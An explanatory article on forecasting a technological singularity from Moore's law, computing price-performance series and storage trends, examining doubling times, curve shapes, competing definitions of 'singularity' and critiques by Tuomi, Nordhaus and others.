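# Forecasting a technological singularity from Moore's law and parallel trends in storage, bandwidth and transport

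## Growth curves, Moore's law and what "singularity" means

A technological singularity is a predicted transformation of human affairs by greater-than-human intelligence or runaway technical progress. Forecasters who try to date it usually plot some measure of technical performance, such as the computing power that a fixed sum buys, over several decades, then extend the line until it reaches a level they consider decisive. Most of their dates fall between 2030 and 2060. The best known, 2045, comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

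Forecasts of a technological singularity usually start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Other forecasters have extended trends in storage, network bandwidth, internet hosts, vehicle speed and world population. All of them rely on simple arithmetic about growth, which causes some of their disagreements. Others arise because "singularity" has at least five meanings in this literature.

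### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Suppose a memory chip holds 100 units of data in 2000 and its successors double that capacity every two years. Capacity reaches 200 units in 2002, 3,200 in 2010 and 102,400 in 2020. On an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal amounts, the first decade's growth is barely visible because the 2010 point is about 3% as high as the 2020 point. A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis by ratios, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Every doubling raises the line by the same amount, and the points fall on a straight line.

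The slope of that line gives the quantity's doubling time. The doubling time equals the years between two readings divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later reading to the earlier one. A rise from 100 to 3,200 in ten years is a factor of 32, or five doublings, so the doubling time is two years.

Logarithmic charts also remove the illusion that exponential growth "takes off" at some point. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, one large field's worth. By the last square the total is 18 million trillion. The emperor becomes unable to supply the rice in the second half, but the number of grains doubles at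 every square throughout, so a logarithmic chart shows a straight line.

### Four curves that are easy to confuse

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor per unit of time. Its formula is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting value and T is the constant doubling time. The quantity becomes very large but is finite at every date.

In double exponential growth, the growth rate grows exponentially. A simple version is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(2^(t/T) − 1), which curves upward even on a logarithmic chart. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next three take about 5.8, 4.2 and 3.2 years. The doubling times keep shrinking, but too slowly for x to become infinite in a finite time. The nth doubling is complete after T · log₂(n + 1) years, which grows without limit as n increases.

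Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, becomes infinite at a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. Its simplest formula is x(t) = C / (t_c − t), where C is a constant and t_c is the fixed future date at which the formula divides by zero. The quantity doubles each time the remaining time until t_c halves. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next three take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes twenty years in total. Some quantities grow faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on self-improving AI, states that for a feedback process to reach one, the time needed to complete each loop must rapidly approach zero.

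The S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Its standard form is the logistic curve, x(t) = K / (1 + a · e^(−rt)), where K is the limit, r is the early growth rate and a sets the starting level. Far below the limit, growth is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/r. As x gets closer to K, each doubling takes longer, and once x passes K/2 it never doubles again.

Data from a short period do not show which of these four curves is right, even though the curves behave very differently in the long run. For example, the four curves below all start at 100 and reach 200 after ten years.

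| Curve | Formula (t in years) | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 400 / (1 + 3 · 3^(−t/10)) | 100 | 146 | 200 | 254 | 300 | 360 |
| Exponential | 100 · 2^(t/10) | 100 | 141 | 200 | 283 | 400 | 800 |
| Double exponential | 100 · 2^(2^(t/10) − 1) | 100 | 133 | 200 | 355 | 800 | 12,800 |
| Hyperbolic | 2,000 / (20 − t) | 100 | 133 | 200 | 400 | infinite | no meaning |

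During the first ten years, all the curves stay within about 6% of the exponential, and the double exponential and the hyperbola agree to within half a percent. Ordinary measurement error would hide these differences. Ten years later, the hyperbola has become infinite, while another curve has reached 300.

A longer data series makes it easier to tell a hyperbola from an exponential, because the two separate clearly over many doublings, but it may not help to tell an S-curve from an exponential. A logistic curve falls short of the exponential it started from by exactly the fraction of the limit it has reached, so at 1% of the limit the shortfall is 1%. A forecaster can therefore have decades of clean exponential data and still learn nothing from the data alone about a distant ceiling. Kurzweil observes that a brief piece of an exponential looks like a straight line, and says this is why people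 expect tomorrow's progress to match today's. The observation is correct, but anyone extending an exponential faces a similar problem, since a brief piece of almost any smooth growth curve looks straight on a logarithmic chart.

### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore was a chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. Past a certain point, too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. At any time, then, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component. In 1965 that number was 50, and it had been growing by roughly a factor of two per year.

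Moore had little evidence for his prediction. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an online history of the prediction, he drew his line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964. He extended it to 65,000 components in 1975 and checked that this was physically possible. At the tolerances manufacturers already achieved, that many components would need only about a quarter of a square inch. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, but called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

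The chips of 1975 came close to the line. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then asked where the growth had come from. Since 1959 the component count had risen about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Together these give 640, leaving a factor of about 100 that Moore attributed to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly packing components closer together and wasting less of the surface. This was the largest contribution, but it could provide at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This is roughly consistent with the growth from larger chips and finer lines alone, since a factor of 640 in sixteen years is a doubling about every 1.7 years.

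This forecast is better than the first because it has a mechanism behind it, but it still got the timing wrong. Moore (2003) recalled in *Keynote Transcript*, a talk to chip designers in San Francisco, that his data had pointed to an immediate break from annual doubling. He had allowed five more years of doubling because a new type of memory chip looked promising, but the chip proved unreliable and the break came at once.

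Moore's revision of the doubling time makes a large difference to extrapolations. Over thirty years, annual doubling multiplies a quantity by about a billion, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 33,000. Mollick (2006) found it curious that people describe Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" for companies when Moore had halved its pace after a decade.

The eighteen-month doubling time popularly attributed to Moore came from an Intel colleague, who was talking about processor performance, which rose somewhat faster than the number of components. Moore also did not expect the trend to be precise or permanent. In the same talk, he told the designers that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever.

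Moore saw the trend as a product of industry effort rather than a law of nature. In Scientific American's interview *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), he said it had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to compete, so they spent what it took, by then some $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development across the industry. The trend has therefore been steady partly because this effort kept rising, and extending it assumes that the effort will continue. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student project, cites a 2008 magazine article in which Moore said a singularity was unlikely ever to occur.

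### Five meanings of "singularity"

The word entered the discussion through an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, remembered a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about technology's ever accelerating progress, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Human affairs as people knew them could not continue beyond it. Later writers, Kurzweil among them, print this as a quotation from von Neumann, but it is Ulam's paraphrase, and Ulam put no quotation marks around it. It contains no date and no mechanism, and there are no intelligent machines in it. (In mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so the image may have been one of wild behaviour and not of mere size. Whether either man meant it so strictly is anyone's guess.)

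The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. His argument gives a reason for growth to feed on itself, but it doesn't establish what curve that growth would follow or rule out that it would level off.

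*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Any of them would bring the singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. Vinge explicitly contrasted his view with von Neumann's, because he thought that without superhuman minds there would only be a glut of technical riches. He also wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, following an S-curve, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

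Kurzweil describes the singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", when change is so rapid that it amounts to a rupture in human history. He concedes that mathematically there is no rupture and that growth rates stay finite. An exponential also has no nearly vertical phase of its own. Where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the chart, and redrawing the axis moves the bend to an earlier or later year. Kurzweil answers that the growth will look infinite to unenhanced humans, who cannot keep up with it. That idea is coherent, but it rests on a claim about human limits rather than on the shape of the curve, so a forecaster needs a separate way to estimate when growth reaches those limits.

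The last meaning is the mathematical one, a formula that becomes infinite at a definite date. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) contrasts the function 1/(1 − t), which has a singularity at t = 1, with 2^t, which has none. Many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. A forecaster who fits an exponential, or even a double exponential, has therefore not found a singularity in the data and must get the date from somewhere else. Fitting a hyperbola does give a date, but no actual computer or economy can reach infinity, so the date can only mark when the formula must fail.

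AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently, with some stressing the type of growth and others self-improvement or the impossibility of seeing beyond the event. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. Chart-based forecasting belongs to Accelerating Change, which in its strong form holds that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves. A person can accept Good's feedback argument and still entirely reject the claim about smooth curves.

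### From a chart to a date

A forecast of this type has four steps: choose a measure, fit a curve to its history, choose a threshold, and read off the date when the curve crosses it. In 1965, Moore instead chose a date, 1975, and read the quantity off his chart.

Moore later gave an example of the full procedure. Answering a question after his 2003 talk, he said he had once plotted the semiconductor industry's revenue against the output of the world economy and found that the lines met in 2017. The measure was revenue, the curve was an exponential, and the threshold was world output. Each step looks reasonable, but the result is absurd because one industry cannot be the entire economy. Moore concluded that the industry's growth had to slow down.

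If computing power grows exponentially, the wait for a given level equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. Suppose a forecaster believes that a computer comparable to the human brain needs a million times the power of today's machine. That is about twenty doublings, which would take 20 years at one year each, 30 at eighteen months and 40 at two years. People use "Moore's law" for all three doubling times, so two forecasters can cite it, agree on the power required and still differ by 20 years. Even a thousandfold error in the power required shifts the forecast by only about ten doublings, or 10 to 20 years.

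Forecasters can count calculations per second, but they want to predict intelligence. Walsh points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it, since exponential growth becomes linear when a measure is replaced by its logarithm. He adds that speed is not intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Vinge based his expectation of superhuman intelligence within thirty years largely on the hardware trend, but he also thought the software would be tricky and would probably arrive only after machines had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If he is right, the date when hardware matches the brain is the earliest likely date for superhuman intelligence, and the hardware trend doesn't show how long the delay after that would be.

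## Measured trends in computing power per dollar

Most singularity forecasts use price-performance rather than Moore's component counts, because component counts don't show how much computing people can afford. Price-performance is the amount of a capability that a fixed sum buys, usually expressed as calculations per second per $1,000. Researchers have extended price-performance series back to well before the integrated circuit, when clerks did most of the world's arithmetic by hand. The main series agree fairly well for the decades after 1955 but differ widely for the years before 1945.

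### How the long series are built

Anyone who builds a long series needs a unit of work that a clerk, an adding machine and a modern processor can all perform. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed the amount of information a machine delivers per second. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives his formula as

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

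The formula's numerator estimates the information handled in one operation, which grows with the machine's memory and with the number of binary digits it treats as one word. The denominator is the average time per operation for a job with seven additions for every multiplication. A person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them averages about 16 seconds per operation. The formula works for almost any machine built since 1940 and, with some guesswork, for an abacus. It leaves out most of what a modern computer does and all the benefit of better software. Moravec (1998) extended the past trend in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

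Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, used a simpler measure in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999). He multiplied operations per second by bits per operation and divided the result by the price of the system over three years. Some of his data came from Moravec, so his series is not independent of Moravec's. Kurzweil plotted instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 "famous calculators and computers" of the twentieth century.

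Nordhaus, a Yale economist, collected data on 253 devices and documented his choices in the most detail. He measured speed relative to manual calculation. He estimated it from the time taken to add two numbers for the oldest machines, from a formula that the researcher Kenneth Knight had calibrated on real machines for those from about 1945 to 1975, and from scores on standard test programs for later ones. His costs include interest at 10% a year, depreciation at 10% and running costs, spread over 2,000 hours of use a year. He adjusted them for inflation with the price index for the whole economy. By his estimate, a given amount of computing became about seven trillion times cheaper between the manual methods of 1850 and the personal computers of 2006.

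Errors could accumulate in an index that chains together different performance measures, so Nordhaus checked his by comparing a modern computer directly with manual calculation. A colleague had a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index. The two figures are very close for such a large range, but they only show that the index tracks arithmetic. On a test of ordinary office programs, performance per dollar grew 52% a year between 1992 and 2002, compared with 62% for the index. The data before 1945 are much weaker. Nordhaus considered only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably reliable, and estimates for a single early machine could differ by a factor of three.

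### What doubling times they find

Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, so dividing 0.693 by a rate gives the doubling time for computing power per dollar. The table shows his figures converted to doubling times, alongside the others.

| Series | Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| Kurzweil | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Kurzweil | around 2001 | 1 year |
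| Gray | 1890–1960 | 7 years |
| Gray | 1955–1985 | 2.3 years |
| Gray | 1985–1999 | 1 year |
| Nordhaus | before 1945 | no clear trend |
| Nordhaus | 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| Nordhaus | 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| Nordhaus | 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus | 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| Nordhaus | 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| Nordhaus | 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Gray and Nordhaus report similar growth in computing power per dollar from 1955 on. Nordhaus's rates for 1955 to 1985 average out to a doubling every 2.1 years, compared with Gray's 2.3, and both find roughly annual doubling after 1985.

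Gray's doubling time of seven years for the period before transistors can be correct as an average even though computing never improved at that pace. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing barely changed until a sharp break, which he places at 1944, and then began to halve every year and a half. Averaging the flat half-century with the fifteen fast years that followed gives a doubling time of almost exactly seven years.

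Kurzweil's early figure is harder to reconcile with Nordhaus's. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 gives a ten-thousandfold gain, while Nordhaus's fitted rates give about twelvefold. A factor-of-three error in the estimates for the old machines is far too small to explain the difference. Labor may explain part of it, because Nordhaus includes running costs. A cheaper adding machine saves little when most of the expense is the clerk's wages, which a measure based on the machine's price leaves out.

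Nordhaus found two abrupt accelerations in computing power per dollar, around 1945 and 1985, separated by forty years of gradual slowing. He could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. A smooth upward curve therefore summarizes his data poorly, however well it fits in a formal test. This matters for Kurzweil's claim of double exponential growth, which rests on an apparently steady acceleration, with the doubling time falling from three years to two to one.

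Gray attributes the annual doubling at the end of the series to hardware improving by 60% a year and software by 40%. At that rate, hardware alone doubles every 18 months. Kurzweil writes that performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the first programmable computers of the Second World War. If he means performance per dollar, his own rates account for about ten of these doublings by 1966, which leaves 22 or 23 for the next 35 years. That averages a little over 18 months per doubling, so the one-year pace must have been fairly recent when he wrote.

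### One exponential out of many S-curves

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest, when the features of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He expects computing power to keep growing anyway, because he sees Moore's law as only the fifth paradigm to drive that growth. The electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census came first, followed by relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving until it exhausts its potential, and development then shifts to another that can still improve. He argues that this keeps the overall trend exponential when it is measured by the best machines available, whichever technology they use.

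He explains the pattern by arguing that engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and that people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. Both are reasonable claims about why a successor technology might appear, but they don't establish when it will appear or how much better it can become. For a chain of S-curves to produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, each new technology has to be ready at about the time improvement in the old one slows, and each has to have a ceiling higher than the last by a similar factor. S-curves do not guarantee either condition. The evidence that computing has met them consists of four transitions between technologies, the earliest of which fall in the period with the worst data.

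Kurzweil says that when one paradigm "runs out of steam, another picks up the pace". This also only partly matches the measured changes of pace. The break in 1944 coincides with the arrival of electronic machines. But the largest change of pace in Nordhaus's data, the acceleration around 1985, came fourteen years after the first microprocessor, without a new paradigm. The slow decade before it also fell within the microprocessor's early years.

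The timing of paradigm shifts in computing also doesn't fit Kurzweil's claim that the time between them halves every decade. In Nordhaus's list of stages, relays last from 1939 to 1944, vacuum tubes from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors from 1971 to the end of his study. The microprocessor is now 55 years old, and engineers still make it from transistors on silicon, so paradigms in computing have been getting longer. Processors with many cores, or chips specialized for graphics and AI, may count as new paradigms, but if any large redesign of a silicon chip counts, it is hard to say what would show that a paradigm shift had failed to happen.

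### Tuomi's critique

Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that no common version of the law ever described the industry accurately, and that people have made it seem to hold by choosing data selectively and changing the law's meaning.

Tuomi starts with the forecast that made Moore famous. In 1975 Moore supported his earlier prediction of 65,000 components with a new memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. He plotted the chip at around 32,000 components but used about 64,000 in his calculations. Intel withdrew it soon afterwards. Tuomi is right that the predicted chip did not exist. Still, 32,000 is only one doubling short after a decade of annual doublings, which is a good result for a forecast.

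His point about dating is more damaging. A chip stays in production for about ten years, and its price and volume change enormously in that time. Memory chips reached 16 kilobits in 1976 if dated by availability, but in about 1983 if dated by when they shipped in the greatest volume, which is closer to Moore's original idea of the chip with the lowest cost per component. Most published charts do not show which convention they follow, and shifting each point by up to seven years can make many histories look like a straight line.

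Tuomi then counts transistors on Intel's processors. They doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared in the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The trend looks irregular and, for a time, slowing, but over the whole period it matches Moore's 1975 forecast. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 24 or 25 months. The popular 18-month version of Moore's law would have put about 1.4 billion more transistors on the Pentium 4. Much of the late catch-up came from memory that Intel moved onto the processor. In 1998 one version of its Celeron chip had 7.5 million transistors and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million, but most of the increase was added memory, so computing performance would not have risen in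 proportion.

Kurzweil had answered most of these objections in his essay before Tuomi wrote. He measured computing speed per unit of cost instead of transistor counts, because speed also reflects improvements in design, such as starting one instruction before the last has finished. If the quantity of interest is calculations per dollar, irregular transistor counts and a doubtful memory chip from 1975 do little to weaken his argument.

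They do not refute Tuomi's evidence on prices, however. Economists who adjusted computer prices for quality found declines of roughly 20 to 30% a year from the 1950s to the 1980s. Tuomi mistakenly converts these into halving times of 45 and 32 months, which are the doubling times for growth of 20 and 30% a year. A price that falls 20% a year halves in about 37 months, and one that falls 30% a year halves in about 23. His conclusion still holds, because halving every 18 months requires a fall of 37% a year, which studies of that period did not find.

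Nordhaus, writing later, found much faster price declines, and he explains most of the gap. Official indexes track the price of a whole computer based on its parts and features, while he measures the price of calculations. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer built around it cost $809. The difference covered disks, ports, software and the box, whose prices fall more slowly. Official indexes also contained almost no direct measure of performance. Tuomi is therefore right about what people paid for computers, but a forecast of when machine intelligence will arrive depends on the price of calculations, and the evidence for a fast decline in that price after 1985 is strong.

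### Why the growth lasted

Moore himself said the trend had become partly self-fulfilling. Randy Isaac, an IBM research manager whom Kurzweil quotes, similarly called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". This fits the behavior of chip makers, who for years published a shared roadmap of where the technology ought to be.

The expectations created by Moore's forecast may have kept component counts on schedule, but they evidently did not set the price of computing. The cost of a calculation was already halving every year and a half in the two decades before he first made the forecast, and the decline did not speed up once the forecast was in circulation. The decline was slower in the decade after 1975, when Moore restated his forecast and his friend Carver Mead named it, than in any other decade since the war.

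Tuomi rejects the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thinks the industry was unusual because it could sell nearly everything it made. Memory chips and microprocessors are general-purpose products, so their makers could spread the design cost over huge volumes and let customers do the hard work of making the chips useful. Believing in Moore's law didn't help when demand fell short. In 1984 customers wanted about a third of what they had predicted, prices collapsed, and Intel gave up its main-memory business instead of spending $400 million on new factories.

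A forecast like Moore's law could be self-fulfilling for chips but not for, say, car engines, because of how chips are built. A chip consists of a vast number of nearly identical parts, and its output is measured in computing steps. If engineers shrink every part by about 30% in length and width, twice as many fit in the same area and the chip can perform more steps at once. No comparable change makes a car travel twice as far on a liter of fuel.

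A faster chip is only useful if memory, wiring and cooling improve at a similar pace and the work suits the machine. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program must run in sequence, parallel processors can make it at most ten times faster. Jobs that split a large body of data into separate shares largely avoid this limit, and the growth of such jobs on the internet created uses for the additional processors. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double about every four years, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in forty years, so manufacturers also need a market that grows to match.

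Growth continued at all of these levels for half a century. The trend depends on several things going well together, including a research effort that has had to keep growing. Insufficient demand could end it, as could the physical limits of miniaturization.

### The end of faster clocks

Kurzweil derives his one-year doubling time for computing power from two trends. The number of transistors on a chip doubles every 24 months, and the circuits also run twice as fast because electrons travel shorter distances. Computing power therefore quadruples in two years, or doubles every year.

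The part of this argument about processor speed failed around 2004. Until then, chip makers had relied on Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. As transistors shrink, each one needs less power, so a chip of a given size uses about the same power however many transistors it holds. Designers could add transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip. Dennard scaling ended when transistors became so small that current leaked through them and produced more heat than the chip could shed. Processor clock speeds had doubled every 2.2 years, from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, but then leveled off at about 3.5 gigahertz. Had they continued at the old pace, a processor in 2026 would run at about 3,500 gigahertz.

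Without the gain in clock speed, Kurzweil's derivation gives a doubling time of two years instead of one. He could not have seen this slowdown in his evidence, because every series in the table ends too early. Gray's ends in 1999, Kurzweil's in about 2001 and Nordhaus's in 2006. The one-year figure comes from about two decades in which clock speeds and transistor counts rose together.

Chip makers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 and measured how well this worked. They used a standard family of test programs that measures both how quickly a machine finishes a single task and how many tasks it completes in a given time, known as throughput. Improvement in single-task speed slowed after about 2005, as the stalled clock speeds would suggest. Because additional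 cores can work on separate tasks, improvement in throughput did not slow until around 2015.

Processor performance has risen about a hundredfold since 2000, doubling about every three years. Coyle and Hampton find that it grew more slowly than the two-year doubling of Moore's law in every part of the period they studied. Nordhaus, by contrast, had found that performance grew much faster than chip density from 1982 to 2001.

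Performance data are enough to test the annual doubling, even without price data. If price-performance had doubled every year from 2001 to 2022, it would have risen about two-million-fold. Processor performance rose roughly a hundredfold, so prices would have had to fall by a factor of 20,000, and a $500 processor would now cost two or three cents. The annual doubling clearly did not continue, at least for general-purpose processors.

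Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computing, once graphics processors and cloud computing are counted, continued to fall rapidly until the mid-2010s and then fell more slowly. In 2009 Moravec wrote that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990, and estimated that computers would need another 20 or 30 years to match the brain. Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, knew of no evidence for such a slowdown and thought recent hardware prices were in line with Moravec's original estimates. Coyle and Hampton's findings support her view for the years before she wrote, but the slowdown they report began at about that time.

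Coyle and Hampton's series ends in 2022, and its test programs mainly measure servers running general software. It therefore can't show how fast computing per dollar has improved on the specialized chips that AI companies bought in large quantities from 2023 to 2026. Coyle and Hampton thought that progress might accelerate again as AI and cloud computing spread. That is possible, but anyone using figures for AI chips needs to check what counts as an operation. Manufacturers quote speeds for numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and a chip can usually perform about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Gray's measure multiplies operations by bits, so it shows no gain from this change, although the extra operations may be very useful for a neural network that tolerates rough arithmetic. Either way, a forecaster who compares recent 8-bit speeds with older 32-bit speeds adds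 about two doublings to the trend that didn't come from cheaper or denser silicon.

### How much room is left

People have long predicted the physical end of Moore's law. Kurzweil expected it by 2019. In its 2001 roadmap, which Tuomi cites, the industry expected most known techniques to approach or reach their limits within 10 to 15 years. Both dates passed, and in 2023 Coyle and Hampton were still describing signs of slowing rather than a stop. Although the limits are real, this record is a reason to distrust precise end dates.

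Tuomi argues that exponential growth makes the exact limit almost irrelevant, since being wrong by a factor of ten would move the date by a few months at most. This is another mistake, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take five years at 18 months each and nearly seven at two years each. His broader point still holds, since even a large error in the limit delays the date only modestly.

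The spacing of atoms gives a rough limit on how long chip features can keep shrinking. Silicon atoms sit about a quarter of a nanometer apart. Suppose the narrowest wires on a chip are 20 nanometers wide, or about 80 atoms (those on the newest chips are narrower), and that nothing works below a width of five atoms because electrons leak through barriers that thin. Widths can then shrink by a factor of 16 and areas by a factor of 256, which allows eight more doublings of transistor density. Shrinking would last another 16 years if each doubling takes two years, or 24 if each takes three. Manufacturers can also add transistors by stacking circuits in layers, but each layer costs money to make and gives off heat that has to escape through the layers around it.

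A forecast from 2026 to 2045 requires nine or ten doublings if price-performance doubles every two years, and nineteen if it doubles every year. On these generous assumptions, shrinking transistors alone would provide slightly too few doublings for the slower forecast and less than half of those required for the faster one. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing, better chip designs, or the sixth paradigm that Kurzweil expects.

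## Measured trends in storage, bandwidth and internet hosts

Kurzweil has written that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially, and his charts include storage, network capacity and the number of machines on the internet as well as processors. If unrelated technologies all follow the same kind of curve, the trend in computing seems less likely to be luck in one industry. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, objects that Kurzweil's claim holds only if a very broad range of trends counts as roughly exponential.

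### Disks, memory and Kryder's law

Kryder's law is the storage counterpart of Moore's law. It takes its name from the 2005 *Scientific American* article "Kryder's Law" and from Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. A hard disk stores each bit as a tiny magnetized patch, so engineers measure progress by density, the number of bits that fit in a square inch. According to the article, density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion, a 50-million-fold increase. The article gave no annual rate. "Was Moore's Law Inevitable", an essay on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, gives the usual figure of a 40% yearly rise in capacity per dollar, which is a doubling about every two years.

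By Scientific American's figures, storage density rose 50-million-fold in 49 years, which is a doubling every 23 months. This is slower than Moore's law, which the magazine took as a doubling every 18 months. Density grew faster from 1990 to 2005, from about 100 million to 110 billion bits per square inch, but this only matched the 18-month rate. These figures don't support the magazine's description of Moore's law as a snail's pace by comparison.

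Higher density lets people afford more storage only if it lowers the price. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, show how to convert density growth into a fall in cost per bit. If the cost of making a square inch of storage stays constant and density rises by a fraction α each year, the cost per bit falls by α/(1 + α) each year. Density growth of 41% a year, which doubles density every two years, therefore lowers the cost per bit by 29% a year.

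Much of the acceleration in disk density in the 1990s resulted from a business decision. According to The Technium, IBM owned the patents and from 1956 to 1991 let density rise by about 25% a year, which kept its profit margins high. In the 1980s competitors began selling smaller disks that improved much faster. In 1990 IBM ordered a 60% annual improvement, the competitors responded, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year. The 25% figure is probably too low. It would have multiplied density only about 2,000-fold by 1990, whereas Scientific American's numbers give 50,000-fold, or 37% a year. Even so, the growth rate clearly changed, and money was part of the reason. Kryder guessed that the industry could double its growth rate with somewhat less than double the research spending.

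The 40% in Kryder's law is therefore an average of a slow period and a fast one, much like Gray's seven-year doubling time for early computing. A forecaster extrapolating from IBM's first three decades would have missed the boom, and one extrapolating from the 1990s would have expected it to continue.

By 2005 the boom was nearing a physical limit because the magnetized patches had become so small that they were becoming unstable. Seagate responded by turning the magnetization at right angles to the disk's surface, which permits stronger fields and smaller bits. Kryder's next idea was to heat each spot briefly during writing, so that a small patch would be easy to magnetize while hot and stable once cool. He expected densities of 400 to 500 billion bits per square inch within four years and a trillion in about six.

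He also expected small disks to replace flash memory, the chip-based storage in memory cards, and he later told Kelly that flash would hit a barrier well before disks did. The Register (2014) called the 2005 article "spectacularly wrong" about small disks. His later forecast was also wrong. Fontana and colleagues found that flash density was growing 33% a year with no sign of slowing and tape density 25%, while growth in disk density had dropped far below the 41% pace.

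Backblaze's purchase records show how much the decline in disk prices slowed. The online backup company paid just over 11 cents per gigabyte in 2009, just under 3 cents in 2017 and 1.4 cents in 2022, according to Blocks and Files' *Backblaze predicts HDD prices will fall to 1¢/GB by mid-2025*. Capacity per dollar rose about eightfold in thirteen years, doubling about every four years. Under Kryder's law, it would have risen eightyfold and the price would have fallen to 0.14 cents.

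Rieber blames the slowdown on the October 2011 floods in Thailand, which destroyed some disk factories. Prices jumped, then stayed fairly flat for the next few years. The floods explain the jump, but not the slow progress over the surrounding decade. From 2017 to 2022, long after the industry had recovered, Backblaze's capacity per dollar grew about as slowly as it had from 2009 to 2017. The decline in prices had also begun to slow in 2010, before the floods.

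Storage prices have risen since 2025, reversing the earlier trend. A 30-terabyte data-center disk went from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, and Seagate and Western Digital have sold their output of such disks through 2027. A flash drive of the same capacity went from $3,460 to $22,600 over the same period. These prices come from VDURA, which has an interest in the comparison because it sells systems that combine disks and flash. But retail prices have risen similarly. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, used eight years of receipts to show that a 20-terabyte disk bought for $249.99 in November 2024 cost $549.99 at the same store two years later. That is $27.50 per terabyte, compared with $18 in 2018. The data-center disk now costs 4 cents per gigabyte, more than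 Backblaze paid in 2017.

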